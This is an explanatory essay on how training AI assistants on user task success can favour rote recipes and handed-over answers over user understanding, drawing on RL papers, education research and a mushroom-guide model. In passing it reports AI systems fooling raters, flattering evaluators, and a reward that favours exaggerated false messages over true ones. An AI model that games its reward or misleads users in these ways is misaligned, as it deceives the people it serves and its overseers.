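# Why training assistants on user task success can favour rote recipes over transferable understanding

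## What it means to reward an assistant for its user's success

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, which its developer has trained further to help people. Much of that further training uses reward. The model writes replies, a person or a program scores them, and the training makes the high-scoring kind more common. What the developer chooses to score therefore has a large effect on the help people get. One natural choice is user task success, which means whether the user completes the task at hand with the assistant available.

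Suppose a user wants to look up each product's price in a supplier's table. The assistant can give a recipe, which is a list of actions that completes the task if followed, such as pasting a formula into cell C2 and dragging it down. It can give an explanation, which also states why the steps work, for example that the 3 in the formula makes the spreadsheet return the third column of the supplier's table. Or it can return the finished sheet. All three complete the task, so all three earn the reward. Next month the supplier adds a column, and the prices move to the fourth. The user who got the explanation can change the 3 to a 4, while the others have to ask again or work out the change themselves. The first user has transferable understanding, which is knowledge that lets a person succeed, without help, on tasks that differ from the one they had help with. The worry is that a reward for task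 success does nothing to produce such understanding and may push training away from it.

### How scores change a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts, and the score is called the reward. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply in each situation. Training adjusts those probabilities.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a maths tutor this way, and their procedure is typical enough to follow step by step. For each problem, the tutor model holds eight complete dialogues with a second language model that plays a student. The dialogues differ because both models choose their words partly at random. Each dialogue gets a single score when it ends. The training algorithm then compares the eight scores with one another:

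$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of dialogue $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the average of the eight rewards, and $\sigma$ is their spread. The algorithm makes everything the tutor wrote in a dialogue a little more likely if $A_i$ is positive and a little less likely if it is negative. The adjustment leaves out the student's words because only the tutor is being trained.

If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and five of the eight dialogues succeed, the average is 0.625, so each success is 0.375 above it and each failure is 0.625 below. If all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however good or bad the tutoring was. The calculation also doesn't depend on why a dialogue succeeded, so a useless remark in a successful dialogue gets the same boost as the sentence that helped.

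### Approval, success now, success later

The most familiar way to reward an assistant is to score approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the replies they prefer, and the model learns to write more like those. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early failure of this approach, in which a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging it. Language models can fool raters in a similar way with flattery or false reassurance, and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* warns that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear.

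Scoring the user's success seems better than scoring their approval, because success can often be checked, as when a program passes or fails its tests, and is harder to achieve just by pleasing people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much approval and outcomes can differ. It trained shopping advisers for customers who could not see the products' features. One version learned from ratings collected at the end of the conversation, and another from ratings collected after a simulation had revealed whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. Language models supplied these training ratings. Then 200 people tried one adviser or the other. Their ratings straight after the conversation were nearly identical, 3.74 out of 5 for the first version and 3.69 for the second, but the second adviser's customers made better purchases. On a scale where a purchase that failed the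 requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and the cheapest suitable product scored 1, the first adviser's customers averaged −0.16 and the second's averaged 0.43. Regret rates were 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

Liang and colleagues explain the gap through the customer's expectations. A customer who rates the adviser on the spot has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the adviser can inflate that guess, but nothing the adviser says changes whether the television has an 8K screen. Their better adviser still learned from ratings, though better-informed ones, so the experiment supports including outcomes in the score but doesn't test scoring on outcomes alone. The outcome was also a single purchase, so the adviser received no extra reward if the customer learned how to judge a television.

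To reward that, a developer would have to wait until the conversation is over, set the user a new task, and score how well they do it without help. Of these rewards, only this one measures transferable understanding directly, but it is also the slowest and most expensive to collect. Some designs do part of this. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, for example, score the student's answers after the tutoring has ended, though on the same problem.

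### Why a program usually plays the user

Even success within a single conversation is expensive to observe in people. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had 10,000 training problems, so one full pass with eight dialogues per problem would take 80,000 conversations. Training therefore uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the user or student. It costs little, can run without breaks, and spares real people from dealing with a half-trained assistant.

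A simulated user is not much like a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained the same small assistant several times and changed only the simulated user. In one run, the simulated user was a language model instructed to role-play a user, and in another it was a model fine-tuned on what real people had typed to chatbots. When 283 people compared the assistants on writing tasks, they preferred the one trained with the role-playing model to the original 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. They preferred the one trained with the more realistic simulator 58% of the time. The reward came from judge models rather than from task success, but there is no obvious reason why a success reward would avoid this problem.

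Models that play the user tend to be cooperative and well organised, and they state what they want more clearly than people do. This also matters when an assistant is rewarded for its user's success. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with fully forthcoming simulated users lost about 11 to 13 percentage points of task success when parts of the users' replies were missing. Training with less forthcoming users did not reliably recover the loss.

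The model that plays the student usually stays fixed throughout training. It can use what is in the current conversation but retains nothing afterwards, whereas a human user might be better at spreadsheets next month because of today's help. Unless the designers build a later test into the reward, it doesn't count any understanding that would help a user later.

### What one such system rewards

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, built the best-documented example of an assistant trained on how simulated conversations turn out. They argue that ordinary training, which scores each reply on its own, most rewards a model for answering at once, even when the request is too vague to answer well. They instead simulate several continuations of the conversation from each candidate reply, each a few turns long, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing the user. The reply's score is the average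 score of the resulting conversations.

The score for a whole conversation $t$, with a user whose goal is $g$, is:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\text{Extract}(t),\, y_g) \;-\; \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] \;+\; R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The term $S$ measures task success. The system extracts the final solution from the conversation and compares it with a reference solution $y_g$. For code, $S$ depends on whether the solution passes the tests; for a maths problem, on whether the answer is right; and for a document, on how closely it matches a target article. The middle term penalises length at a rate $\lambda$, up to a maximum of 1, because people have to read and write the text. The last term is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

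The success term in this formula takes the solution from the conversation no matter who wrote it, so an assistant that writes the whole program scores as well as one that helps the user write it. A paragraph of explanation that leaves the final solution unchanged lowers the reward because it adds length, unless the judge rates it engaging enough to make up for the penalty.

The training improved the assistant on the measures Wu and colleagues chose. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and compared it with the original model instructed to ask clarifying questions. Averaged over the three kinds of task, task performance rose by 18.5% and judged interactivity by 46.3%. These are relative gains from a low base. On hard maths problems, for example, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%. The trained model also picked up the useful habit of checking what the user wanted before writing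 code. When asked for a function to split a text file into words, it checked first, while the untrained model guessed and got it wrong.

Wu and colleagues also ran a study in which 201 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with one of the assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original. This is decent evidence that the reward made a better collaborator. The study didn't test whether participants became better writers, because nobody had to write another document alone afterwards. "Long-term" in this work means a few turns further into the same conversation, so the reward's horizon, meaning how many of the user's future tasks it counts, is a single task.

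In CollabLLM the assistant can do most of the work itself, but in *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) it can only watch and talk while a simulated user moves around a virtual kitchen and cooks. A finished dish earns 1 point and a prevented error 0.30, with small deductions for false alarms and long conversations, so any success outscores any failure. After twelve rounds of training, the rate of success within the time limit rose from 33.3% to 42.2% on scenarios kept out of training. The experiment was small, with only thirty test scenarios, and results varied a good deal between runs. With a different simulated user, the gain was 3.3 percentage points.

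In their comparison of existing models in the same kitchen, users guided by Meta's Muse Glimmer finished 40.7% of their tasks in time, and users guided by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished 40.2%. Judge models also scored the quality of the guidance on criteria such as accuracy and relevance, giving Muse Glimmer 21.6 and Astra 76.0. This shows that two assistants can earn nearly the same reward for finished dishes even when the quality of their guidance differs greatly. It does not show that recipes beat explanations, because the judges were not looking for explanations in particular.

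### How far developers train this way

Researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce took part in those two projects, but both are research prototypes. Less public detail is available about commercial products. *Real-time RL for Composer* comes from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use in a cycle of about five hours, so it can release an improved version several times a day. In a test against the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Keeping an edit is a loose kind of outcome, since the user may or may not know how the code works.

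One company's post about one coding agent does not show how much the makers of general-purpose assistants rely on user outcomes, or how they would weigh them against approval. So the argument is best read as conditional, applying if a developer rewards an assistant mainly for its users' success on the tasks at hand.

### The argument in premises

The argument has five premises:

1. The reward counts success on the training tasks, and nothing the user does afterwards.
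2. On those tasks, a recipe does at least as well as an explanation.
3. Training strengthens whatever scores higher.
4. Recipes fail on variations of the task.
5. Handing over the answer scores higher still.

Premises 1 to 3 together support the conclusion that training gives explanations no advantage over recipes, and that wherever recipes score strictly higher, they will replace explanations. The phrase "at least as well" also allows exact ties. When a recipe and an explanation tie, the comparison that drives the training comes out at zero, as it did for the eight successful dialogues, so success alone favours neither. The rest of the score, such as a penalty for length, then determines which becomes more common.

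With premise 4 added, it follows that people who use an assistant that has learned to give recipes will do well on familiar tasks and badly when the task changes and they are on their own. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) provides a precedent for this idea in a formal model where telling a listener what to do works best for a single choice, while describing what makes a choice good works better over many.

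Premise 5, together with 1 and 3, supports the conclusion that training will gradually shift the assistant from giving users recipes to doing the task for them. This conclusion does not depend on how well people adapt recipes when the task changes.

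## Recipes, answers, explanations and understanding

A recipe and an explanation can use mostly the same words, so the argument requires definitions that distinguish them. One broken spreadsheet formula can show the differences.

A user keeps product names in column A and has pasted a supplier's table into cells E2 to G50, with product, stock and price in its three columns. In C2 the user types `=VLOOKUP(A2,E2:G50,3,FALSE)`, which finds the product from A2 in the supplier's table and returns the price from the third column. That works. The user then drags the formula down the column, and some rows show #N/A, the error for a lookup that finds no match. An assistant could send any of these replies:

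- The corrected formula, `=VLOOKUP(A2,$E$2:$G$50,3,FALSE)`, ready to paste over the old one.
- The clicks that repair it. In Excel, double-click C2, select `E2:G50` inside the formula, press F4, press Enter, and drag the cell down again.
- A worked example from another sheet, where H1 holds an exchange rate. `=B2*H1` is right in row 2 but gives zero in row 3, where it has become `=B3*H2` and H2 is empty. `=B2*$H$1` is right in every row.
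- An account of how cell references behave. A plain reference such as E2 stands for a position relative to the formula's own cell, so it shifts when you copy the formula. In C10, eight rows down, the lookup covers E10 to G58 and misses the supplier's first eight products. A dollar sign keeps the letter or number after it from shifting.

Supplying the corrected formula is answer handover, meaning the assistant provides the finished result or leaves only trivial work, here pasting the formula and dragging it down. What counts as an answer depends on the task. Those same steps were a recipe when the task was to fill an empty price column, but this user's problem is the formula itself, and the assistant has fixed it.

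The clicks are a recipe because they leave out the reasons the user would need to change them. The account of references gives those reasons, so the user can work out the repair or alter it. That makes it an explanation, and it would still be one if it included the clicks. The worked example states no reason, though a reader could infer one from it.

*Improving Procedural Skill Explanations via Constrained Generation* (Dass, Bowlin and colleagues, 2026) describes what the reasons should cover for someone learning a procedure: how each step depends on the current situation, what goal it serves, and how the problem divides into smaller ones. For the price column, that means knowing that references shift, that every row has to search the whole table, and that the product and the table are separate parts of the formula, of which only the product reference should move.

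Transferable understanding is knowledge in a person, not a kind of reply, and any of the four replies might or might not produce it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes a similar distinction for tools that check factual claims. Someone who remembers that one claim was false may still not know how to check the next, so designers have to aim for transfer separately.

### Rules without reasons

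Mathematics teachers were arguing about this distinction long before AI assistants existed. Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, pointed out that teachers and pupils use "understanding" to mean two things. Relational understanding is knowing what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is having a rule and being able to use it, which Skemp had earlier dismissed as "rules without reasons".

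Skemp describes a boy who had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers, and putting a point back so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers together. The boy then used the same method for division, and got 0.08 for 4.8 ÷ 0.6 instead of 8. He had also learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the other two and subtracting from 180°. He got ten questions right that way, then got the next five wrong by using the method on exterior angles. Skemp doesn't think this was stupid, since the boy was extending what he knew and couldn't tell from it where the method stopped working.

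Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. When he first arrived in a town, he learned a few fixed routes, such as the one from his lodgings to the office. Later he wandered around and built a mental map. Someone who knows only fixed routes is lost after one wrong turn, but someone with a mental map can work out a route between any two places on it and recover from mistakes.

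He also gives the case for rules. They are usually easier to learn, they produce a page of right answers sooner, and they take so little thought that even mathematicians with relational understanding often work by rule. His case for relational understanding, which he openly favours, rests mostly on classroom anecdotes and analogies, so the paper is more useful for defining the difference than for showing how much it matters.

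In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984, better known in its 1986 version), Hatano and Inagaki applied a similar distinction to people who have practised a procedure many times. Routine experts are fast and accurate but inflexible, such as an amateur gardener who grows Saint Paulias successfully in an automatically controlled greenhouse without knowing what the plants need. Adaptive experts also know why the procedure works, like an experienced farmer who can cope with unusual weather or a plant disease.

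Routine skill can still carry over to other tasks. Hatano reports that third-graders who took abacus lessons became faster and more accurate at adding and subtracting on paper, mainly because both tasks use the same basic number facts. Their understanding of why carrying and borrowing work did not improve. So the premise that recipes fail on variations of a task needs an exception for variations that reuse the same steps, where practice with those steps helps.

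### What understanding lets a person do

Asking people whether they understand is not much use, since Skemp's rule-following pupils would sincerely say that they do. Hatano and Inagaki instead say that someone performs a skill with understanding if they can explain why it works, or can at least judge whether variations of it would work, or can modify it when conditions change.

A working definition can build on this. A person understands a method to the extent that they can predict what it will do, repair a step that fails, adapt it to a change, and recognise when it does not apply. The price column gives a case of each:

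- Before dragging the original formula down, the user can say that C10 will look for the product in A10 and will search the wrong block of cells.
- The user selects the whole formula before pressing F4, which fixes the table in place but also turns `A2` into `$A$2`, so every row shows the first product's price. They see why and take the dollar signs out of that reference.
- The user wants stock levels in column D and copies the formula sideways, which turns `A2` into `B2`. They write `$A2`, so that the column stays put while the row still changes, and ask for column 2 of the table instead of column 3.
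- A row shows #N/A although the dollar signs are in place. The user leaves them alone, looks elsewhere, and finds a stray space after the product's name.

The definition doesn't require people to be able to state the principle, which Hatano and Inagaki count as the most explicit form of understanding. Many people use dollar signs flexibly in spreadsheet formulas but would struggle to say what a relative reference is, while others can recite the textbook explanation without being able to apply it.

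### How much has to change

"Adapt it to a change" covers anything from a new row to a new program. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of research had failed to settle whether far transfer happens, because researchers were comparing studies in which different things had changed. They sort the changes along nine dimensions. Three concern what the person carries over: the type of skill, the change in performance that researchers look for, and the memory demands. The other six concern the setting: field of knowledge, physical place, time elapsed, purpose, social situation, and modality, such as speech or writing.

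By these standards, a user who repairs a second lookup formula that afternoon has shown very little transfer. The same user might meet the exchange-rate problem six months later, in a new job and a different program, with nobody to mention dollar signs. That occasion would differ from the first on at least four dimensions. Barnett and Ceci conclude that no single number can describe how well far transfer works. The evidence for transfer is substantial under some conditions, but researchers haven't tested others that matter. *Brief Strategy Training in Aging* reports that Barnett and Ceci expect transfer to be most likely when a person applies a general principle to a specific task, when the old and new tasks have similar requirements, and when the new task makes few demands on memory. An explanation can supply only the general principle, because the other conditions depend on the next task.

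The simpler labels, near and far transfer, remain useful as long as they refer to the right kind of similarity. Near transfer is success on a close variant of the original task, and far transfer is success on a task that shares only its principle. *Fundamental Mechanisms of Human Learning* (2025) objects that taxonomies of transfer often rely on surface features such as the subject or the setting. In the spreadsheet, these features mislead in both directions. The exchange-rate sheet involves multiplication and shows zeros, but its fault is the same as the price column's, a shifting reference. The stray space produces the same #N/A in the same column, but its cause is unrelated. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) argues that this kind of resemblance also misleads experts when a problem shares the vocabulary of their field but has different causes. That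 is a good reason to count recognising where a method stops applying as part of understanding it.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose the assistant writes a recipe with a branch for every likely variation, such as one step for copying down, another for copying sideways, and a check for spaces if the error remains. A user with this list can handle every case on it. If they memorise it, no test drawn from the list will distinguish them from someone who understands.

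But such a list gets long quickly. The lookup formula contains three cell references, A2, E2 and G50, and each can have a dollar sign before the letter, before the number, before both or before neither. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions of one short formula. A shorter recipe could have the user decide, for each reference, whether it should move when they copy the formula, but that recipe would contain most of the explanation. So the difference between a branching recipe and an explanation is partly one of degree, and depends on how many unlisted cases the user could work out.

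Ivy, an AI coach that Dass and colleagues built for a graduate course, shows how easily a recipe can be mistaken for an explanation. It draws on a model of each procedure that specifies the condition for every step and a branch for failure. In one sample answer, about a puzzle that involves ferrying guards and prisoners across a river, Ivy tells the learner to put a guard in the boat if the arrangement is safe, and otherwise to reconsider who should travel. The learner could follow these steps without knowing what makes an arrangement safe. The raters, all members of the Ivy team, scored 80 answers for features such as whether the steps depended on conditions, which is also true of a branching recipe. They did not measure what learners could do after reading the answers.

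Readers of a worked example have to work out for themselves why it works. The psychologists Gick and Holyoak studied this with a puzzle about destroying a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to send weak rays from several directions so that they meet at the tumour. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes an experiment in which people read two stories built on the same idea and wrote down what the stories had in common before trying the puzzle. Of those who described the shared principle well, 91% solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 40% of those who gave a middling description and 30% of those who gave a poor one. The same examples can therefore give some readers a usable principle but not others. The figures don't show that finding the principle caused the success, because more able people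 may both write better descriptions and solve more puzzles.

With an explanation, the opposite can happen, and a reader can recite it but not use it. Educational researchers call this inert knowledge, which *Promotion of knowledge transfer and retention in year 2 medical students* describes as knowledge that people have but cannot apply in new situations. Gick and Holyoak produced something close to this in the laboratory. They had people memorise a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, together with two irrelevant stories, and then gave them the tumour puzzle. Only 20% found the solution. When the experimenters mentioned that an earlier story might help, 92% did. Nearly everyone had the knowledge they needed, but most did not notice that it applied to the puzzle.

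Noticing a problem's structure isn't always enough either. In *Promoting Complex Problem Solving by Introducing Schema-Governed Categories of Key Causal Models*, people who had practised sorting problems by their causal structure got better at detecting that structure but no better at applying it. A user might likewise recognise a shifting reference and still put the dollar sign in the wrong place.

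An accountant who has used spreadsheets for twenty years but forgotten which key adds the dollar signs needs only "F4". That reply is about as bare as a recipe can be, but it doesn't reduce the accountant's understanding, because they already know how cell references work. Explaining relative references would waste their time. Even the corrected formula would remind them of the principle as soon as they saw the dollar signs.

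### Text, reader and match

Recipes, answers and explanations are kinds of text, and someone who reads them with the task in mind can usually tell them apart. Understanding is something the reader has, and whether a text produces it depends on how well the text fits the reader, including what they already know and what they are trying to do. Skemp noticed that pupils who want only a rule take it and ignore the careful groundwork around it. Hatano and Inagaki found something similar among college students translating a letter from English. Students who expected an evaluation looked up more words and took longer than the others, but did less to work out the passages whose meaning they had to infer. A user with a deadline may well do the same with an excellent explanation, taking the formula and skipping the rest.

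The text still determines what a reader can get from it without extra work. Hatano and Inagaki suggest that very precise instructions reduce the chance to learn, though they admit that the evidence was thin. A cook who follows "two medium onions, cut finely" has to adjust to the onions at hand and may discover how the quantity affects the dish, while measuring out one and a half cups of onion, processed at dial 2, requires no adjustment.

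A little notation shows what this means for the reward. Write $S(u, h, T) = 1$ if user $u$, with help $h$, completes task $T$, and 0 otherwise. A reward for user task success on the original task $T_0$ is:

$$R = S(u, h, T_0)$$

Now write $u_h$ for the same user after the help has ended. Their transferable understanding is their average success on changed tasks with no help at all:

$$U = \text{average over changed tasks } T \text{ of } S(u_h, \text{no help}, T)$$

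All four replies about the broken formula can give $R = 1$, while $U$ may be high after one and zero after another. Skemp's walks through the town raise the same difficulty, since an onlooker who saw him get from one place to another couldn't tell whether he was following a fixed route or using a map. He added that it is hard to tell from a pupil's marks on paper how the pupil reached them.

Rewarding the assistant for including reasons would not solve the problem, because it would reward explanations that the user recites or skips and penalise the one-word reply to the accountant. It is even harder to judge whether a reply suits the user when the user is simulated. A language model playing a confused office worker has very probably been trained on a lot of text about dollar signs, so it may be closer to the accountant than to the office worker, and may need only a list of clicks.

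An outcome reward can still reflect understanding when something goes wrong partway through the task. If the steps fail because the user's program has no F4 shortcut, a user who knows what the dollar signs are for can type them in. A user who has only the steps is stuck, but can ask the assistant what to do next.

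## Why a recipe is enough on familiar tasks

Someone who only has to finish the task at hand needs to know what to do, but often not why. Premise 2 rests on this idea, and Sumers and colleagues built a model that shows when it holds. In their paper a person speaks to a machine, so applying the model to an assistant means treating the assistant as the speaker and the user as the listener.

### A guide and a mushroom picker

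In the model, a guide advises a picker who knows nothing about mushrooms. There are nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three textures. A mushroom's value is the sum of its points for colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1), so a spotted green mushroom is worth 3 and a striped blue one −3. At each patch, the picker takes one mushroom from three different kinds, scores its value and moves on. Researchers call this a contextual bandit, a problem where the best choice depends on the options at hand and no choice affects later options.

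The guide knows every value but sees only the first patch and can send only one message. An instruction names a kind of mushroom. A picker who takes it literally picks that kind if it is there and otherwise chooses at random. Sumers and colleagues call an instruction a partial policy because it settles the choice in only some patches. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2". The picker then treats every other feature as worth 0 on average and favours whichever mushroom looks best.

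The present utility of a message $u$ is the score the picker can expect in the visible patch $s$:

$$U_{\text{present}} = \sum_{a \in s} \pi(a \mid u, s)\, R(a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid u, s)$ is the probability that the picker takes mushroom $a$ after hearing the message, and $R(a)$ is what that mushroom is worth. The future utility, $U_{\text{future}}$, is the average of the same quantity over all 84 possible patches. If the picker will visit $H$ patches in total, the message is worth this much per patch:

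$$U = \frac{1}{H}\, U_{\text{present}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right) U_{\text{future}}$$

$H$ is the horizon. When $H = 1$, the second term disappears and only the visible patch counts. This happens when training rewards only success on the present task.

Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, worth 1, a striped red one, worth −1, and a solid blue one, worth −2. Applying the model's rules to three possible messages gives these values:

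| Message | First patch only (H = 1) | Average later patch | Two patches (H = 2) | Four patches (H = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spots are worth 1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is worth 2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is the best of the three for one patch, the description of spots is best for two, and the description of green is best for four. A guide with $H = 1$ has no reason to mention green, because the first patch has nothing green in it, even though the description of green is the most useful thing the picker could learn.

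Sumers and colleagues ran the comparison from all 84 starting patches. With $H = 1$, instructions earned an average of 1.75 points, which is the average value of the best mushroom in a patch and therefore the maximum. At long horizons, descriptions did better. In an earlier workshop version, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), guides who could send either kind of message used only descriptions once $H$ was above 2.

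With three mushrooms in a patch, descriptions do nearly as well as instructions even at $H = 1$, because a single description often singles out the best mushroom. Instructions have a larger lead when the patch holds five. Most real tasks offer far more than five possible actions, which suggests that recipes have an even larger advantage there. However, the model limits a description to one feature, while a real explanation can cover several, and it assumes that the picker follows every instruction perfectly. It also covers only single choices, whereas a recipe usually has several steps.

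In this model, rewarding only success on the present task can favour an exaggerated explanation over an accurate one. In the patch above, the true message "spots are worth 1" earns a reward of 0.77 because the picker still sometimes takes the wrong mushroom. The false message "spots are worth 2" would earn 0.99 because it makes the picker more likely to take the right one.

Sumers and colleagues also asked 99 people to act as guides. Each chose messages from menus to advise tourists visiting one, two or four patches. The guides favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for the others, so people do adapt their help to the number of patches a tourist will visit. They mostly avoided exaggeration, though, choosing true descriptions even where a false one would have scored higher. Nobody told them how the tourists did, so their choices reflect their own sense of what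 would help.

### When an explanation would score higher

The model's later patches are drawn at random, so most differ from the first. An assistant's users might face altered tasks much less often. A task is altered if it changes after the assistant has replied, such as when the supplier's new file has an extra column, and the user has to finish it with the help they already have. To see how much that frequency matters, suppose, with invented numbers, that a recipe succeeds on 95% of familiar tasks and 20% of altered ones, while an explanation succeeds on 85% and 70%.

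If a share $a$ of the tasks are altered, the average scores are:

$$\text{recipe} = 0.95 - 0.75a \qquad \text{explanation} = 0.85 - 0.15a$$

| Share of altered tasks | Recipe | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| One in six | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 40% | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two approaches score equally when one task in six is altered. When fewer are altered, the recipe scores higher even though it fails four out of five users whose task changes, because there are so few such users.

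The effect of a longer horizon can be calculated from the same numbers. Suppose the first task is familiar, a share $q$ of the later tasks are altered, and the user does those later tasks without asking again. The altered share of all $H$ tasks is then $q(1 - 1/H)$. If every later task is altered, the explanation wins by 0.78 to 0.58 when only one later task is counted. If one later task in five is altered, the explanation and the recipe tie at $H = 6$. If only one in ten is altered, the altered share never reaches the one in six needed for a tie, so the recipe wins at any horizon. A developer who wants a reward that favours explanations therefore has to make sure that enough of the later tasks it counts differ from the first.

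One obvious objection to this example is that the assistant could give the steps and add a sentence about why they work. Suppose this combined reply succeeds on 95% of familiar tasks, like the recipe, and on 70% of altered ones, like the explanation. If 5% of tasks are altered, it scores 0.94, which beats the bare recipe by only 0.025. A length penalty like the one in CollabLLM would outweigh that margin if it deducted more than 0.025 for the extra sentence. If no tasks are altered, the margin is zero, and the bare recipe scores higher under any length penalty. Premise 2 is therefore most secure when tasks never change after the help and training penalises longer replies.

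### How people use recipes

There is some direct evidence that detailed steps help people with the task at hand. In a study described in *Using instructions in procedural tasks*, people did two macramé tasks and received detailed instructions at different times. Those without access to detailed instructions were the slowest. But the study compared more instruction with less, rather than steps with reasons. The psychologist Charles Judd came closer to that comparison in an experiment described in *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning*. People aimed at underwater targets, and one group first heard an explanation of refraction. The explanation made no significant difference at first and helped only after the water's depth changed. Premise 2 requires only that the two groups do about equally well on the familiar task, as they did here.

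*The Interaction of Principles and Examples in Instructions*, a study of computer text editing, found a case where premise 2 fails. Learners often struggle with instructions general enough to cover many different tasks. If the instructions come with no example, or with one that doesn't match the learner's first task, a principle that gives the reason for part of the procedure can help even at the start. The reason may help learners work out what an ambiguous step means. A reward for task success would favour that much explanation. But an assistant can often avoid the ambiguity by giving more specific instructions. If it can see the user's spreadsheet, it can write "select `E2:G50`" instead of the "select the range" that a manual would have to use.

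A recipe is also more likely to fail the longer it is. If a user carries out each step correctly 99% of the time, a five-step recipe works 95% of the time, but a twenty-step recipe works only 82% of the time, which is less than the 85% for the explanation in the invented example. An explanation might help the user notice a slip and recover from it, though it would also work less often if the user had to work out all twenty steps from it. So premise 2 is weaker for long procedures. Training would not necessarily favour explanations for them, though, because an assistant can also raise its score by doing more of the steps itself.

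Training with a simulated user can hide this weakness. *Language and Experience* (2025) found that computational models learning games from written advice processed the advice more reliably than people did on average. A simulated user that gets 99.9% of steps right would complete the twenty-step recipe 98% of the time, so the reward would favour long recipes that many real users could not finish.

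People can also infer more from a recipe than it states. Sumers and colleagues modelled this with a "pragmatic listener", a picker who asks which values would have made the guide choose this message. If told to take the spotted red mushroom, this picker concludes that spots are probably good. With the messages that people wrote in the experiment, a picker who took them literally averaged 0.79 points in later patches, while a pragmatic picker who also had to infer the horizon averaged 0.94. All of that gain came from instructions, where pragmatic inference added 0.42 points, whereas with descriptions it lowered the score by 0.07.

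This is a serious objection to the idea that recipes teach nothing, but premise 2 still holds. Suppose that users who think about a recipe in this way succeed on 45% of altered tasks instead of 20%. The recipe's shortfall on those tasks drops from 50 percentage points to 25. The share of altered tasks at which the two approaches tie rises from one in six to two in seven, so the reward favours recipes over a wider range of conditions, although they do less harm.

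The inference can also go wrong, because it depends on what the listener thinks the speaker was trying to do. In the workshop version of their paper, Sumers and colleagues paired a guide who cared only about the first patch with a picker who assumed the guide was thinking further ahead. The picker read too much into the message and did worse than one who took it literally. A user could make the same mistake with an assistant that learned from success on single tasks. After receiving `$E$2:$G$50`, they might decide that every reference needs two dollar signs and lock the product reference too.

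### What training does with a small difference

Premise 3 says that training strengthens whatever scores higher. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how the balance between replies shifts when a model follows the reward in very small steps. Suppose there are only two replies, a recipe with probability $p$ and an explanation with probability $1 - p$, and write $\Delta$ for the recipe's average score minus the explanation's. Their equation then reduces to:

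$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p}{1-p} = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The left-hand side is how fast the log-odds of a recipe change. Whether they rise or fall depends only on the sign of $\Delta$. With 5% altered tasks, $\Delta$ is 0.07, and recipes become more common until they have almost entirely replaced explanations. With 40%, $\Delta$ is −0.14, and explanations replace recipes. If $\Delta$ has the same sign but is closer to zero, the result is the same but takes longer to reach.

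At one in six, $\Delta$ is zero and training favours neither reply. Sinha and colleagues argue that one option will take over even when rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't support this for two replies alone, but it does when there is also a worse reply. Suppose the model gives a recipe half the time, an explanation 30% of the time and a useless answer 20% of the time. The recipe and the explanation both score above average, but the recipe gets a larger boost because it is more common, so its lead over the explanation grows as long as useless answers remain. Training could therefore strengthen a model's initial habit of listing steps even if recipes are no better than explanations.

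Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, called a KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. This stops the takeover short of completion. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty, and for two replies it implies:

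$$\frac{p_{\text{recipe}}}{p_{\text{explanation}}} = \text{starting ratio} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Starting from an even split, with $\Delta = 0.07$, the recipe ends up at 80% if $\beta$ is 0.05 and at 99.9% if $\beta$ is 0.01. With 40% altered tasks and $\beta$ at 0.05, it ends up at 6%. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result, that a fixed penalty cannot stop a single strategy from taking over if the gap in reward is large enough relative to $\beta$.

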